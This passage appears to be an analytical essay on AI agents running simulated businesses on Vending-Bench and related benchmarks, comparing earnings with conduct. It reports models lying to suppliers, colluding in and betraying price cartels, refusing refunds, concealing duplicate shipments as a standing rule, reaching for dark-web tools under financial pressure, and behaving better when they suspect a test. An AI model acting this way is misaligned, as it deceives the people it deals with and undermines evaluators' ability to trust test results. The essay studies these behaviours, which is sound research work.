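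Customers pay less when a cartel breaks down, so this betrayal didn't harm them. But it suggests that agents which cheat the public together won't necessarily trust one another for long. TechFeed reports that Sol finished that arena round first with about $7,400, followed by Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

### Invented prices and hidden shipments

In September Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Elon Musk's Grok 4.7. Each model ran six times alone, and then all three ran together in four arena games. Because models often misremember prices, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models lied to suppliers by this definition.

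Opus 5.5 no longer joined cartels. It considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it emailed a new supplier a long list of prices that it claimed its previous distributor had charged for months. In fact, it had known that distributor for about three weeks, and it had calculated the list by multiplying the prices it really paid by about 0.79. It also refused to refund customers.

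GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than either of the other models. It lied to rivals as well as suppliers and refused most refunds. When suppliers sent the same shipment twice by mistake, Grok hid this from them and wrote the practice into its notes as a standing rule. Many of the lies in these tests were improvised during a negotiation, but Grok's rule is an exploitative policy because it is a lasting practice that gains by concealment.

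### Whether the dishonest models earned more

The balances below come from runs in which each model was alone. All of them are averages over five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels in every arena game |
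| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Joined cartels, lied about refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Joined cartels, lied to suppliers and customers |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers |

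GPT-6 Astra led this group without telling a lie, which is encouraging for the optimists because it shows that a model can be honest and earn more than nearly all its rivals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten its record by mid-November with $16,484, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had nothing to do with scruples, although it behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty. In the arena, it charged far more for a Coke than its competitors and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped. It earned more, without needing to become less honest, when Andon Labs set it to reason less, perhaps because long reasoning used up the space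 it had for remembering the business.

Opus 4.8's weak haggling is harder to classify. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. That gap may be due partly to Opus 4.7's skill and partly to the rival offers it made up.

Comparing two models from the same developer does not solve the problem. Opus 5.5 gave up cartels and earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but both balances come from solo runs, where no cartel was possible. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned $1,087 less than GPT-6 Astra, but Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra's average alone. A year of trading also costs $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, and a cheaper model may be worse at business for reasons unrelated to honesty.

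A proper test would keep the model the same and change only its honesty. Researchers could stop a run just before the agent emails a supplier, make two copies, and have one copy quote a true price and the other a false one. Both copies would then trade until the end of the year. If researchers repeated this often enough to average out luck, the average difference in final balances would show how much the lie was worth. They could also forbid lying in half of the runs and see how much income the rule costs.

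### What a single lie can earn

Although no one has run that test, some of the lies clearly worked. On the sixth day of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then falsely told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which saved Opus 35 cents a can. The lie may not account for all of that saving, because the new supplier might have accepted $1.00 if Opus had simply asked.

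An agent can also save money by treating people badly over refunds. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as factors that determine a machine's sales, but not the machine's reputation. If refusing a refund has no effect on later sales, each refusal saves about $3.50, however much the agent values future profit. Customers are then in the same position as travellers at the restaurant beside the railway station.

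Refunds cost little, though. An agent that paid 200 refunds of $3.50 in a year would spend $700. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none, yet GPT-5.5 earned more when the two competed in the arena. A model that buys stock well can cover the cost of treating customers fairly.

In a Harvard study of 20 models, Soltes and Jung found agents that stopped considering refunds to save the cost of thinking about them. The saving on each decision is tiny. A year on Vending-Bench takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so even with an expensive model such as Astra, a message costs only 14 to 27 cents on average. But an agent that already expects refunds to earn nothing would regard even 14 cents as wasted. It would then miss the occasional refund worth paying, such as one to a customer about to complain to a regulator.

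### Why some agents held back

Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, but its reasons were not especially moral. It described one proposal as "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". The difference in motive matters because an agent that, like Kant's prudent merchant, behaves well only out of self-interest would collude once it realised that the management never punishes anyone.

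Fable 5 gave some of the strangest explanations. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival, and reasoned that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Its moral judgement was sound but did not determine what it did. Anyone who believes that moral judgements always motivate would have to say that this one was either insincere or outweighed by the profit.

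Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily somebody could detect an offence rather than on how much harm it does, though it warns against reading too much into one evaluation. A profit maximiser would set roughly the same limits, because insurers investigate false claims, whereas a supplier rarely finds out that a rival's quote was invented.

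Training could also explain why a model refuses to commit insurance fraud but tells tactful lies in a negotiation, even if it never estimates its chances of getting caught. Developers can easily recognise insurance fraud when they train a model, so they can teach it to refuse. They will have more trouble spotting a tactful lie, and may even reward it by accident because it gets a better price.

### Agents that are losing money

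Most of the leading models in these tests were making a profit, so they had something to lose. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) looked at businesses in worse shape. The researchers built a simulated economy at ETH Zurich of small companies run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt after ordinary coordination failures. They then examined which tools a struggling agent would use to win its money back when some of the options were harmful, such as activities on the dark web. They also tested how readily agents using a web browser would complete a purchase when the page obscured that it was illicit.

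The researchers found that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them, and that the agent's ways of escaping that pressure are often harmful. They repeated the work in December 2026 with 16 newer models, two of which were "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Even a perfectly calculating agent would become more dangerous as it neared bankruptcy. Suppose a fraud has a 20% chance of bringing in $1,000, and otherwise the authorities discover it and close the business. If the honest business is worth V, the fraud pays when

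0.2 × (V + 1,000) > V,

which means when V is below $250. A business worth $2,000 would turn the fraud down, and one worth $50 would try it. The owner of a fleet of agents would therefore be unwise to judge them only by how they behave in a good year.

Not every model necessarily calculates this way. An agent that is short of money might turn to the dark web because it correctly calculates that it has little left to lose, or because it was told to make money and its legitimate tools have stopped working. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the agent's losses the same and varying what it would forfeit if caught.

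### What the simulations leave out

The known final day is an obvious weakness in Vending-Bench because it gives a selfish player a reason to cheat, but it doesn't fully explain the agents' dishonesty. Opus 5.5 invented prices on days 6 and 200, and Grok 4.7 did so on day 303. On day 6, suppliers still had almost the whole year to penalise Opus 5.5 for lying.

Weak enforcement probably matters more. A supplier who accepts a false quote on trust cannot punish the buyer for it, and the management always sends the same reply, so it won't deter an agent that has already written to it twice. The imaginary machine is in San Francisco, where real traders who fixed prices could go to prison. A more realistic test would let suppliers share information, let customers post reviews and have the management occasionally investigate. If the same models then became honest, that would support the optimists'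 view. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace lied much less once they both faced a penalty and were reminded to watch their reputation.

The instructions also strongly encouraged the models to think only about money. Some people argue that a model told that only its balance counts may treat the exercise as a game, just as people who are honest in ordinary life bluff in the board game Diplomacy. Others reply that Diplomacy players have all agreed to be deceived, whereas nobody told these models that lying was allowed. They add that many people would run the imaginary machine honestly even if they knew that only the score counted.

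Both sides can agree that a small change in the instructions might matter a great deal. TechRepublic describes another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. This means that the agents are not pure profit maximisers, which would ignore such a rule whenever breaking it would increase profit.

### Models that suspect a test

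Some models correctly identify their customers as simulated. Fable 5, for example, considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that would cheat simulated customers might still treat real ones fairly.

Claude Fable 5.2 was much more suspicious in November. It remembered the academic paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand for each product. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and took a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. It finished the year twelfth, with $9,628. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result, and the model's suspicion was partly justified, since Andon Labs does plant dishonest suppliers.

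Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting improper shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. After peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

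In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a possible test shaped something it chose to do, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct Vending-Bench results for evaluation awareness. A model might be more or less honest with real suppliers than with simulated ones.

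### Changes from one version to the next

The models' conduct has not steadily improved or worsened as they have become more capable. Claude models lied in February, stopped in May and started again in June. They colluded in every arena game in July and in none in September. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were honest with suppliers, but then GPT-6 Sol was not, although Astra and Sol are from the same generation and both are very good at making money.

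Models that earned similar amounts under the same rules behaved differently, which suggests that honesty doesn't come from calculating long-run profit correctly. Andon Labs gave Astra and Sol the same goal and time horizon, so the difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from how OpenAI trained them. Similarly, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* became more deceptive when El and Zou trained them to win over an audience.

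Buyers should therefore not assume that a new version of an agent will behave like the previous one. They also cannot rely on a general reputation for safety, given how Opus 5 behaved just after Anthropic had praised its honesty.

### Whether these agents are far-sighted and well calibrated

The optimists' claim is about agents that look far ahead and forecast accurately, and they can fairly object that having a language model run a vending machine tests neither quality very well. A year is long for an AI evaluation but short for a business. DuPont took decades to face the consequences of its pollution, and an agent whose simulation ends after 365 days can't face anything comparable.

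These agents also struggle to plan over the full year they are given. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has to summarise its earlier work and loses some of the detail. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes. An agent that gives full weight to income months away may still forget what it promised a supplier a month ago.

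The models are also far from making as much money as possible. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, and even Gemini 4 Carbon made only about a quarter of that. Much of the shortfall could be earned honestly, by finding cheaper suppliers and keeping the machine full. The models' lies are therefore poor evidence about what an ideal profit maximiser would do. Such an agent might find most of these lies not worth the trouble, or might tell fewer and choose them much better.

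No one has yet measured how well these models judge their chances of getting caught, the kind of calibration the argument most depends on. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by asking an agent, just before it sends a false quote, how likely the supplier is to find out, and comparing its answers with how often suppliers find out over many runs. They would need a simulation in which suppliers sometimes do.

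When agents trade with real money, their forecasts look worse. The figures on Andon Labs' own site for *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which all fifteen businesses lost money in 77 hours, allow a comparison of the three models:

| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 per business on advertising, which limited its losses. An agent that had forecast these results correctly and cared only about its balance after 77 hours would have spent none of the $1,000.
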